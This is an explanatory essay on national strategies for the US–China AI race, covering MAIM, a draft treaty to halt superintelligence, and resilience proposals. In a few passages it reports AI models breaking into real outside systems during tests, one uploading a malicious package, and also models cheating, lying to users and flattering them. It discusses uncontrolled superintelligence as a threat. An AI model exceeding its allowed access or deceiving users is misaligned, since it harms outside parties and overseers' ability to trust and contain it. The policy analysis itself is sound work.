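The authors picture such a project as a compound in the American desert, using chips the government has commandeered from private companies. A large fraction of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Hendrycks says Beijing could pressure them through their families, though he is careful not to accuse them of spying. If the project excluded them, it would lose much of its talent.

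The paper includes a decision tree of what might follow. It has these branches:

| What happens | Where it ends |
|---|---|
| China sabotages the project | Escalation |
| Nobody sabotages it, and whichever country is ahead loses control of a recursion | Omnicide, the death of everyone |
| China gets ahead, keeps control and builds a superweapon | China crushes the United States |
| The United States gets ahead, keeps control and builds a superweapon | The United States crushes China |
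| The leading country keeps control but gets no superweapon | Escalation |

In the last and least obvious case, America gets ahead and keeps control of its AI, but the research falls short of superintelligence. The balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing has seen Washington try to dominate China and responds accordingly. According to the authors, a Manhattan Project would typically lead to extreme escalation and, at worst, to omnicide.

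The tree assigns no probabilities, so it cannot show which outcomes are likely. A supporter of the race could accept every branch and still think an American victory likely enough to justify the risk. That supporter might also object that the tree omits the ending Aschenbrenner hoped for, in which America offers China a settlement rather than crushing it. But the tree does show how much has to go right for America to win. China must hold back, America must stay ahead, its engineers must keep control of the AI, and the AI must produce a decisive weapon.

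### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the nuclear standoff between powers that each have a secure second strike. The authors see the same general pattern in AI. One country seeks a monopoly, its rivals find that they can deny it one, and an uneasy standoff follows. MAIM would exist alongside MAD rather than replace it. Hendrycks said on the podcast that he chose the acronym largely to allude to MAD. He gave the threat that superpowers already pose to each other's power grids as another example of this kind of deterrence.

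MAD, however, relies on retaliation, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, or what strategists would more strictly call prevention. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Because it relies on prevention, they think many of the requirements for nuclear deterrence do not apply. A saboteur does not need forces that can survive a first strike. The victim does not need to know who was responsible, because a government that expects someone to wreck its project already has a reason not to start. In their view, MAIM would also only have to hold for some years, until states could verify what their rivals were doing, whereas MAD has had to prevent nuclear war for generations.

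A threat to act first is easier to believe than a threat to retaliate. A president whose cities are already in ruins gains little by destroying the enemy's, a problem that troubled nuclear strategists throughout the Cold War. A state that ruins a rival's training run removes what it feared. But the saboteur has to guess what the rival is about to achieve, while a government retaliating against a nuclear attack can at least be sure the attack took place.

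### Terrorists, chips and drones

Threats of sabotage are meant to deter governments, which have something to lose. Terrorists may not, so the second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, is meant to keep them from obtaining or misusing advanced AI. States would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium, and companies would guard model weights against theft. Developers would also build in safeguards against misuse, much as DNA synthesis firms screen orders for the sequences of known pathogens. Chips are the easiest of these to control because few companies can make the best ones, and each costs $30,000 or more. The authors report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, so a group without chips should struggle to train a capable model.

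Anthropic wants export controls mainly to keep China behind. Hendrycks and colleagues worry mostly about smugglers and rogue states, and they think China has its own reasons to help.

The third part, competitiveness, lets the rivalry continue in other fields, such as robots, drones and chip-making. The most urgent task is to reduce America's dependence on Taiwan for AI chips. Hendrycks cites forecasters who put the chance of a Chinese invasion this decade at 20% or more, and an invasion would wipe out the American advantage in computing power. The authors also want clear legal duties for AI agents and policies to reduce the disruption caused by automation.

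### A description and a proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the name MAIM for two claims, and Delaney complains that replies have confused them. The descriptive claim is that states are already in a position where they will sabotage one another's bids for superintelligence. The prescriptive claim is that they should accept this position and make it safer. A reader can accept either without the other. Abecassis agrees that states will respond if a rival pulls ahead, but he does not think MAIM as designed would deter them. Someone else might think that governments are not yet paying much attention, and that they should start building such a regime for that reason.

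The authors are inconsistent about how far MAIM already describes the world. In the paper they call it the default regime, but in the TIME article they expect that it "will become the default regime" as nations recognise the possibility. On the podcast by Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks said that he was describing where the world might be later and that China was not yet talking in these terms. MAIM is therefore best read as a forecast, and Delaney has estimated its likelihood from his own rough judgements. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. He considers each step more likely than not, but the chance of all three is about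 25%.

The authors also have a practical reason to present the forecast as a fact. They say MAIM needs no treaty to begin, only a shared recognition among states that they are in it. Persuading officials that the standoff exists therefore helps create it. Hendrycks said his main task was "socializing" the idea, so that it would be available when AI suddenly alarmed people in power. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety urged policymakers to implement the strategy, and the TIME article called on Washington to make clear that it would retaliate against any destabilising AI project.

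By September 2025 the meaning of "MAIM" had changed. Hendrycks and Khoja now called the default "unstructured preemption", in which frightened states attack on poor information, and kept "MAIM" for the more orderly arrangement they wanted instead. This usage is clearer than the original paper's. When Rehman and colleagues warned of attacks launched on bad intelligence, Hendrycks and Khoja replied that any race to superintelligence would carry that danger, with or without MAIM. The reply supports their account of the default, but defending MAIM in its new sense also requires showing that declared threats and inspections would make such attacks less likely.

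## The case for an enforced halt

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race to superintelligence, and Hendrycks wants states to keep one another from winning it. Advocates of a halt think no country can win. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a machine far more capable than its makers, the first country to build one loses everything along with its rivals, even with a two-year lead. A government that believed this would give up nothing by stopping, and would want nobody to build the machine, including its own laboratories.

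Rendall and colleagues make the point in terms of international relations. A state that controlled a superintelligence might replace the anarchy among states with a hierarchy and put itself at the top. But if the superintelligence escaped control, "it might itself become the hierarch".

### Can anyone control it?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI's governance team, is the most detailed plan for a halt. Scher and colleagues defend its technical premise only briefly. Automated training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until an AI system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the system made a particular choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Users can still talk today's models out of their safeguards, and the models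 sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts. Scher and colleagues infer that developers who cannot solve these easier problems are not on course to solve the harder problem of controlling superintelligence in time.

They think an uncontrolled superintelligence might kill people deliberately, to stop them from building a competitor, or incidentally, while pursuing goals that don't include human survival. The misbehaviour of current models is good evidence that present training methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence about what a far more capable system would do. On that question, their case relies partly on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, 38% of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilisation-scale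 catastrophe at 10 to 25%.

Those figures are alarming, but they do not support the claim that winning is worth nothing. At a 10% risk, the first country to build superintelligence would have a 90% chance of keeping control of it, and a government might take that gamble if it regarded defeat by its rival as nearly as bad as extinction. Scher and colleagues reply that regulators of nuclear power and other industries refuse to accept risks hundreds of times less likely than this one. But a regulator who turns down a reactor does not have to worry that a hostile state will build it instead. The argument from self-interest is overwhelming if catastrophe is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky believes, but at 10% it works only if a government can be confident that its rivals will stop too.

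### From a pause to a prohibition

The first widely noticed proposal was modest. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Developers would use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts could audit. The letter collected 31,810 signatures. It cited human cloning as a technology on which society had already "hit pause", but did not explain how anyone would enforce a pause on AI. The laboratories did not stop, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty, developers had trained about 30 models at or above GPT-4's scale by 2025.

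Business Insider reported that Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for Time that month, Yudkowsky (2023) pointed out that AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and guessed that making superintelligence safe could take at least half as long. He argued that researchers would also have to succeed at the first attempt, since a serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for armed forces. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power used in training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved.

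Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, and that they should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* was a typical headline, and some readers concluded that he wanted to threaten countries with nuclear attack. Yudkowsky answered that he had never proposed using nuclear weapons first. He feared that Russia, say, would build a forbidden data centre believing that a nuclear threat would make the allies back down, and that the allies would bomb it anyway. He argued that the allies could prevent that misunderstanding by stating their resolve in advance.

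This is orthodox deterrence reasoning, and it addresses a rival who doubts the threat but not a nuclear-armed rival who believes it and builds superintelligence anyway, perhaps because its leaders think the technology is controllable. One reader who discussed the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99% but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20%.

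*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, an early draft that Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI helped to write, put the idea of a ceiling into treaty language. The argument reached a much larger public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares predict human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and current understanding. They do not argue that humans could never build one safely, though critics often leave out this qualification.

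A month later the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its earlier letter had asked for a pause that would end after some months, but the statement calls for a prohibition that would end only with broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, and strong public support. This reversed the burden of proof. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the statement, and by August 2026 the institute listed 134,015 signatories. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe. Support for the aim is real, but the statement is a single sentence, and its signatories did not have to agree on who would inspect whose data centres or what would happen to a country that refused.

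### How a treaty would limit computing power

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit computation instead because it is measurable and training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and a few companies dominate the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

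The draft counts the arithmetic operations in a training run, known as FLOP, and measures groups of chips against the H100, an Nvidia chip.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty | Above 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Any smaller training run | Above 10²² operations | Prior approval and monitoring |
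| Any training run | Below 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Owning a cluster of chips | More than 16 H100s or their equivalent, about $500,000 in 2025 | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

These limits are strict. The 2023 letter would have allowed anything up to GPT-4, which took at least ten times as much computation as the draft allows. DeepSeek-V3, close to the best model available in mid-2025, took three times the draft's ceiling. The draft sets the ceiling low because of uncertainty about where danger begins, and it describes all its numbers as guesses. The limits are consistent with one another, though. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could not practically train a forbidden model.

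Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each country would find all its larger clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities. Big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to their destination, and a factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them. Countries outside the treaty generally could not buy new chips, which would give them a reason to join.

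Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Under the draft, people could keep using existing models, including the versions of ChatGPT that predate the treaty. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so linking the chips with slow cables would hinder training but still allow finished models to run. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of declared work to see whether the results matched. They would have to be on site at first, because the authors think secure monitoring devices inside the chips are two to five years away. Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could begin, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the code in writing.

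The most intrusive part of the draft concerns research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, after four years 16 H100s could do in nine days what had once taken them two years, and governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore bans or controls work on more efficient general-purpose training and on better AI chips, while allowing narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. This is more practical than it may sound, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff. But a few people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI, and Scher and colleagues admit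 that such efforts would be much harder to detect.

Small clusters are another weak point. The authors think states could find a site with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. Their limit is 16 chips, well within the range where they doubt their own methods, so they count on sales records, domestic police and whistleblowers to find the clusters those methods miss.

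### Inspection and force

A country that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But every member of the treaty's Executive Council must consent, and at first the only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The version on the book's website, MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a 15-member council that approves inspections by majority vote. The two-country council better reflects who holds power in AI, but it makes formal inspection weakest where suspicion would be greatest. To compensate, the November draft has both countries run their own intelligence operations and offers asylum to whistleblowers.

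Penalties would begin with extra monitoring, trade sanctions, frozen assets and visa bans. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities of any country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that country had signed the treaty. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was hitting and what would end the attack, and could not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members would agree in advance not to treat the attack as aggression. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first, and members could still attack it after it left.

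The resemblance to MAIM is deliberate. Scher and colleagues favour gathering chips in known places partly because the chips would be easier to disable there. Unlike a MAIM strike, the attack would in most cases enforce a rule the target had accepted, and it would follow a process meant to rule out mistakes. The precedents they cite include the Stuxnet worm, the 1998 bombing of Iraq and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. These cases show that states will use force to stop a weaker country's weapons programme, but they offer little guidance on what China would do if American aircraft destroyed a data centre near Shanghai.

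### What the proposers claim about states

Several of the draft's central claims are technical: that nobody can yet control a superintelligence, that large training runs need chips that governments can find, that models below the ceiling are safe with 2025 algorithms, and that inspectors can tell training from ordinary use. Computer scientists are well placed to judge these claims, and the last two can be tested by experiment.

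Scher and colleagues expect leaders who understood the danger to agree to a halt. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore argue that the two countries must bring in everyone else, and think they could do so by offering access to chips and applying sanctions where necessary. Abecassis compares the arrangement to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against a common threat.

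These claims have thinner support. MIRI's authors concede that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea left it and built them despite sanctions. Four exceptions would be a respectable record for most treaties, but a treaty to enforce a halt would fail with even one. In the notes on the book's website, MIRI says that its authors are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

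The claim that a halt is in every state's interest is partly technical and partly political. Even if the technical part is true, governments will act on it only if they believe it. Roussel and colleagues find in a game-theoretic model that states must believe losing control would be bad enough before they will halt. Realists doubt that even frightened rivals would trust each other to stop, and whether inspections could make up for that lack of trust is a separate dispute.

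The authors acknowledge that their treaty would forgo useful technology, surrender the American lead, hurt financial markets and give governments surveillance powers that they could abuse, possibly for decades. They answer the concern about abuse by arguing that the present course could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They would lift the restrictions once safety researchers had a record of success over several years and agreed on methods that work.

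### The draft in late 2026

MIRI says members of both houses of Congress have asked for concrete proposals, but no government has adopted this one. MIRI restated the draft in May 2026 with the same thresholds, and in July Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published it in the proceedings of a conference on safe AI. They still judged that it would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but that the political will did not exist.

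The first judgement was easier to accept in 2025. The draft leaves existing models running because, as of August that year, they did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Since then, according to Rendall and colleagues, AI engineering has come to rely heavily on coding agents. If existing models can help to design their successors, a ban on new training leaves part of the danger in place, and inspectors would also have to watch what people ask those models to do. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that such controls would be more invasive.

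MIRI proposes that Washington and Beijing start with small political steps. They would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then open secure lines between senior officials and notify each other of major training runs, and only then negotiate limits. A government could take the early steps without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

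## What security scholars propose instead

Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and Yudkowsky agree on little except that the arrival of superintelligence will decide the contest. The security scholars who published strategies from 2025 onwards mostly doubt this or refuse to stake national security on it. They ask how a country could come through the arrival of very capable AI in reasonable shape, even if it finished second or something went badly wrong.

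### Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. It starts by reversing MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Washington could make the promise official doctrine, and would show restraint in using new AI-based capabilities to avoid looking bent on subjugating anyone. Mazarr doesn't expect Beijing to trust the promise alone, but he sees it as a base for further steps, such as working together to stop terrorists from designing biological weapons with AI.

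The United States would also monitor foreign AI closely enough to know which abilities were advancing fastest, notice accidents and trace attacks to their source. Mazarr thinks this monitoring will come to matter more than intelligence about foreign armies. The country would also keep investing in AI and in its economy's ability to use it, so that no rival gained a lead that could frighten Washington into doing something desperate.

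But the strategy centres on resilience. Part of this is protecting AI itself by dispersing and concealing data centres, defending them against missiles and hackers, and building spare capacity. The larger part is protecting everything else, for which Mazarr wants sturdier infrastructure, far better cybersecurity, public training for emergencies and practice at working with damaged systems. Resilience should prevent any attacker from expecting to escape retaliation, as secure second-strike forces did in the Cold War.

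The promise is the weakest part of the strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology, and cyber commands prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. Each side would probably keep finding the other's hackers in its networks, unsure whether they had come to spy or to sabotage. The promise would also require Washington to leave a Chinese project alone even if it believed the project was about to escape control. And a government that conceals its data centres makes its own reassurances harder to check. Still, the rest of the strategy needs little trust, so a government could continue with it if the promise failed.

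### Why it matters that AI arrives gradually

Mazarr can give up threats because he expects no moment at which an attack would be worth a war. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields. He thinks cause and effect in biology or strategic decision-making are too complex for more intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Even when AI makes a real discovery, somebody still has to validate it and manufacture something based on it. He also expects developers to need training methods beyond those used for today's language models, which would open several routes to superintelligence. A country behind in one field could then still lead in another.

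He adds that leaders already seem to see things this way. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports on Chinese thinking describe experts who expect a long competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

A gradual process can still be fast. An intelligence recursion would also consist of small steps, but a thousand of them might fit into a year. Validation and manufacturing would also slow progress in medicine or aircraft much more than in hacking. And uneven progress isn't reassuring if AI gets good at finding submarines early.

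Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change everything, though he thinks resilience would absorb some of the shock. Forecasts have since become less favorable to his view. Croxton (2026) wrote in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published on the military news site Defense One in November 2026, that experts think superintelligence may come as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could set off a runaway loop. The experts may be wrong, as AI forecasters often have been. But Mazarr himself says that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and a general in Beijing or Washington who believes such a forecast may act before learning whether it is right.

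### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller try to depend less on any forecast. Their AGI Rideout strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

They argue against an all-out race because it needs too many things to go right. *ANALYTICAL EVALUATION REPORT* (2026), an anonymous blogger's long review of the strategy, lists five assumptions they pick out: that America gets to AGI first, the benefits arrive quickly, rivals refrain from preventive attack, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. Each may be plausible, but if each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be only about one in three.

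The strategy has two main parts. The first is to make the American AI ecosystem harder to disrupt, which according to the review means hardening and dispersing infrastructure, adding redundancy and protecting key people. The second is to develop counters to whatever new weapons AI gives an adversary, quickly enough that the adversary never sees a chance to use them. The review describes two bodies proposed for this work, a National Intelligence Center for AI to watch for dangerous military applications and a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up the response.

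The name comes from nuclear strategy, where a force that can "ride out" an attack provides a secure second strike. In the Cold War this gave leaders time, because a president whose submarines were safe at sea did not have to launch missiles on a warning that might be false. Frelinger and Mueller want the same calm in the AI competition. If Washington knew it could absorb a rival's breakthrough, it would have less reason to take risks to achieve one first, and the rival would have less to gain from aggression.

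The reviewer identifies a weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons do not improve themselves, and a hundred surviving warheads can ruin a country no matter how many the enemy has. With AI, there may be no level at which a country has enough. If a rival's systems were improving themselves, a data centre that survived intact but a year behind might be of very little use, and surviving the transition would only postpone defeat. The strategy is easier to defend if its aim is to preserve the nuclear deterrent and a working society. Fearon examines whether a superintelligence could neutralise that deterrent.

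The reviewer also accuses Frelinger and Mueller of contradicting themselves, because they doubt that spies could tell when a rival was close to AGI but want an intelligence centre to spot dangerous uses of it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, since a laboratory may pass a threshold without any outward sign, while a navy that wants to hunt submarines with AI has to build sensors, put them in the sea and practise.

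How Beijing would interpret the preparations is a harder problem. Frelinger and Mueller think that fortifying data centres reduces tensions, while Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the opposite. Much may depend on what gets hardened, since few people would mistake better hospital software for preparation to attack.

### Who can live with the accidents

Both of those strategies treat resilience mainly as protection. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that it could also determine who comes out ahead. The pentathlon consists of five races that Colin Kahl, a former American defence official, and Jim Mitre of RAND distinguished in *Foreign Affairs* in July 2025. In four of them, the United States and China are competing to develop AGI, to turn AI into military power, to spread it through their economies and to dominate the AI that the rest of the world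 uses. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both should want to avoid. A country can be ahead in one race and behind in another, so "winning the AI race" is a vague goal.

Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable when a system is so complex that nobody can foresee how its failures will combine, and so tightly connected that nobody has time to step in. AI agents make both conditions worse, because companies put them into systems that are already complex and the agents act very fast. Jackson lists early cases in which agents leaked sensitive information or wiped a company's code. He also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

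Jackson then borrows Jeffrey Ding's distinction between a sprint to advanced AI and the marathon of putting it to use. Whoever wins the sprint gets a stream of benefits, but also of costs from accidents, misuse and unemployment. Success in the marathon depends on benefits minus costs, added up over the years. In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up that starts later but has 5% lower costs eventually overtakes the winner.

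Suppose, to use invented figures, that AI brings a country benefits of 100 a year and damage of 95. The winner gains 5 a year. A runner-up with 5% less damage gains 9.75, so if it starts three years late, it catches up in total gains a little over three years after that. If the damage is only 20, the winner gains 80 a year and the runner-up 81, and catching up takes more than two centuries. Jackson's argument is therefore much stronger if AI does nearly as much harm as good than if it does far more good. He says himself that resilience matters more as the risks get worse, and that the damage seen so far is modest.

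The illustration also holds each country's costs constant and assumes that the runner-up gets the technology. If the leader's benefits kept compounding, a small saving on accidents would never make up the difference. The idea is still a good hedge, though. Jackson finds that neither the American nor the Chinese national AI plan treats managing AI accidents as a source of advantage, and much of the work could fall to cities, power companies and ordinary firms, as it did in Cold War civil defence.

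### Is a fast race safer than a slow one?

Strategists disagree about whether more time would help. The volume by Kreps and colleagues opens with two papers that give opposite answers.

Sarah Kreps fears the uncertain wait for AGI more than its arrival. She compares the wait to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow misjudged each other through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI, once it arrived, might help keep the peace, because governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side. Each country could run its own system and still agree with others on common testing methods.

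The benefits Kreps describes depend on rivals being able to see one another's progress, so a fast race in secret would have none of them. She assumes that rivals can follow test results, the scale of training and other outward signs of progress, but admits that a government could lose by opening up while its rival stayed secretive.

Miles Brundage thinks fast races tend to be careless, and he would counter the pressure to hurry with common safety standards, audits and incentives to comply. In the same volume he points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers were getting a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held one back for many months. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users. Brundage fears that if armed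 forces adopted AI in the same hurry, they might stumble into a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate before any human understands what is happening. The term comes from the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

Kreps and Brundage disagree less about strategy than about dates. On Kreps's timetable of 15 to 30 years, a faster advance could spare the world a decade or more of mutual suspicion. Brundage's forecast of 2027 left almost no time to save. Recent forecasts are much closer to his. But the best part of Kreps's argument, that governments need to see what their rivals are doing, does not depend on her dates. It matters even more if governments have only months to correct a misunderstanding.

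### Planning for the crisis nobody chose

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, doubt that governments will get to choose a strategy calmly. George W. Bush meant to reduce America's commitments abroad until the attacks of 11 September 2001. Barack Obama was pulling back from the Middle East when the Arab uprisings began, and the Biden administration wanted stable relations with Russia until Russia invaded Ukraine. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events beforehand, but they mostly had not planned for the worst that could result. Chorev and Predd want leaders to work through the hard trade-offs of an AI crisis in advance, because ideas that seem unnecessary today may look obvious once a crisis has begun.

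*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which participants played the senior committee of the National Security Council and had to recommend a response to an AI emergency. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed more routine preparations, including regular exercises with AI companies and a way of reviewing incidents afterwards. It also wanted the United States to discuss with adversaries how to respond to AI incidents as they happen.

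Other work at RAND has looked for steps that make sense under several strategies at once. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compared six possible national strategies and ended with a list of "no-regret" measures. In September 2026 RAND went further with what it called a Freedom of Action strategy. As Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes it in his newsletter (*Import AI 473*, 2026), the United States would spend now on AI safety, on ways to verify agreements, on modernising its security agencies and on emergency plans, so that it could change course later.

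RAND identifies five open questions, including how close the danger is and whether one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage. The options it lists range from American dominance to a worldwide moratorium, and include hardened settlements where some people might survive if everything else failed. Only months earlier, by contrast, Mazarr was confident that a sudden grab for power belonged to "a world that's not likely to exist".

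Keeping options open costs money, and it is also risky because some options expire sooner than others. A government can decide to speed up AI development in almost any year, but halting it gets harder as chips spread and algorithms improve. A country that waits for certainty may therefore lose the option to halt.

### What if a failure cannot be survived?

Resilience is the ability to recover from a disaster, and many in the AI risk community think the worst disaster would leave nobody to recover. In *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project recall their earlier prediction that the AI race would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Spare power stations and better emergency drills would not remedy either. The team proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, making all AI research public and letting dozens of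 companies catch up with the leaders, so that nobody is far ahead when the most dangerous work begins.

Cibralic (2026) raises the same worry from inside RAND. *The Strategist's Dilemma* argues that leaders owe special protection to their own citizens but must also prevent grave harm to anyone, and that they should rule out some strategies because of the risk of irreversible catastrophe before they weigh national advantage. This fits poorly with Jackson's method, which subtracts damage from benefits. Jackson acknowledges the limit and confines his argument to futures that fall short of extinction.

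Some evidence came between 30 July and 9 September 2026, when Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar break-ins by their own models.

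These were normal accidents almost exactly as Perrow described them. An ordinary mistake in setting up a test combined with a model's unexpected persistence. They also support Mazarr's warning early in the year that the first of a long chain of alarming moments might be only months away. The world survived them, and the companies could study what had gone wrong and try to fix it. On that evidence, resilience is worth paying for, particularly the general kind that protects ordinary firms, since the intrusions came from American companies' own models and not from a foreign power.

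These incidents are poor evidence that later failures will be survivable too. The models were trying to finish a test, and Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide. Better recovery plans might not help against a more capable system that tried to stay hidden. The record of past accidents also includes only those that left someone alive to record them, so it would look much the same shortly before one that killed everyone. The incidents do undermine the hope that careful laboratories can reliably contain a dangerous model while they test it, because at least three leading developers failed to do so within months of one another.

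Such an accident could also start the kind of crisis strategists fear. If an American model under test had broken into a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion by an American system and heard Washington call it a mistake. Mazarr's promise of restraint would have helped only if the two governments already had a way to verify Washington's account.

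## Does a lead in AI become national power?

Jackson borrowed his distinction between a sprint and a marathon from Jeffrey Ding, whose book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is the fullest scholarly argument against assuming that the country with the best AI will become the most powerful. Ding expects AI to matter a great deal, but he thinks technologies of this kind take decades to change the ranking of great powers, and that the country that makes the breakthrough often isn't the one that gains most.

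### Inventors and ordinary engineers

Ding disputes the leading-sector account, which holds that a country rises by dominating a new and fast-growing industry. Its firms enter the industry first, earn monopoly profits and use the money to stay ahead. Scholars have used this account to explain Britain's rise through cotton textiles and Germany's later challenge to Britain through chemicals. A government that accepts it will pay for star scientists and try to keep their discoveries from leaking abroad, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner wants for AI.

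Ding's own account is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving for decades, are used in nearly every industry, and bring their full benefits only when people change other things to suit them. In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview, Ding says that electric cars are not such a technology, because better electric cars will do little for AI, while AI will transform how firms make electric cars.

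No great power can keep such a broad technology to itself, so Ding asks how widely each country puts it to use. He often gives the example of the electric factory. At first, owners replaced their central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts, which saved them very little. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory. Somebody had to work out how to do that in thousands of different workplaces, so Ding writes that "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most".

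### How the United States overtook Britain

Ding's clearest case is the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. Germany led the world in chemistry and exported the most advanced chemicals, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. Yet the United States replaced Britain as the top economic power, in both total output and output per person, when by the leading-sector account Germany should have.

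In *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview with Schneider, Ding credits the "American system of manufactures". Machine tools cut parts precisely enough to fit any machine of the same model, so workers no longer had to file each part by hand. The method spread through the makers of sewing machines, bicycles and much else. Other countries had more inventive genius and better research centres, but America had land-grant universities across the country that taught practical mechanical engineering, and closer ties between its engineers and entrepreneurs.

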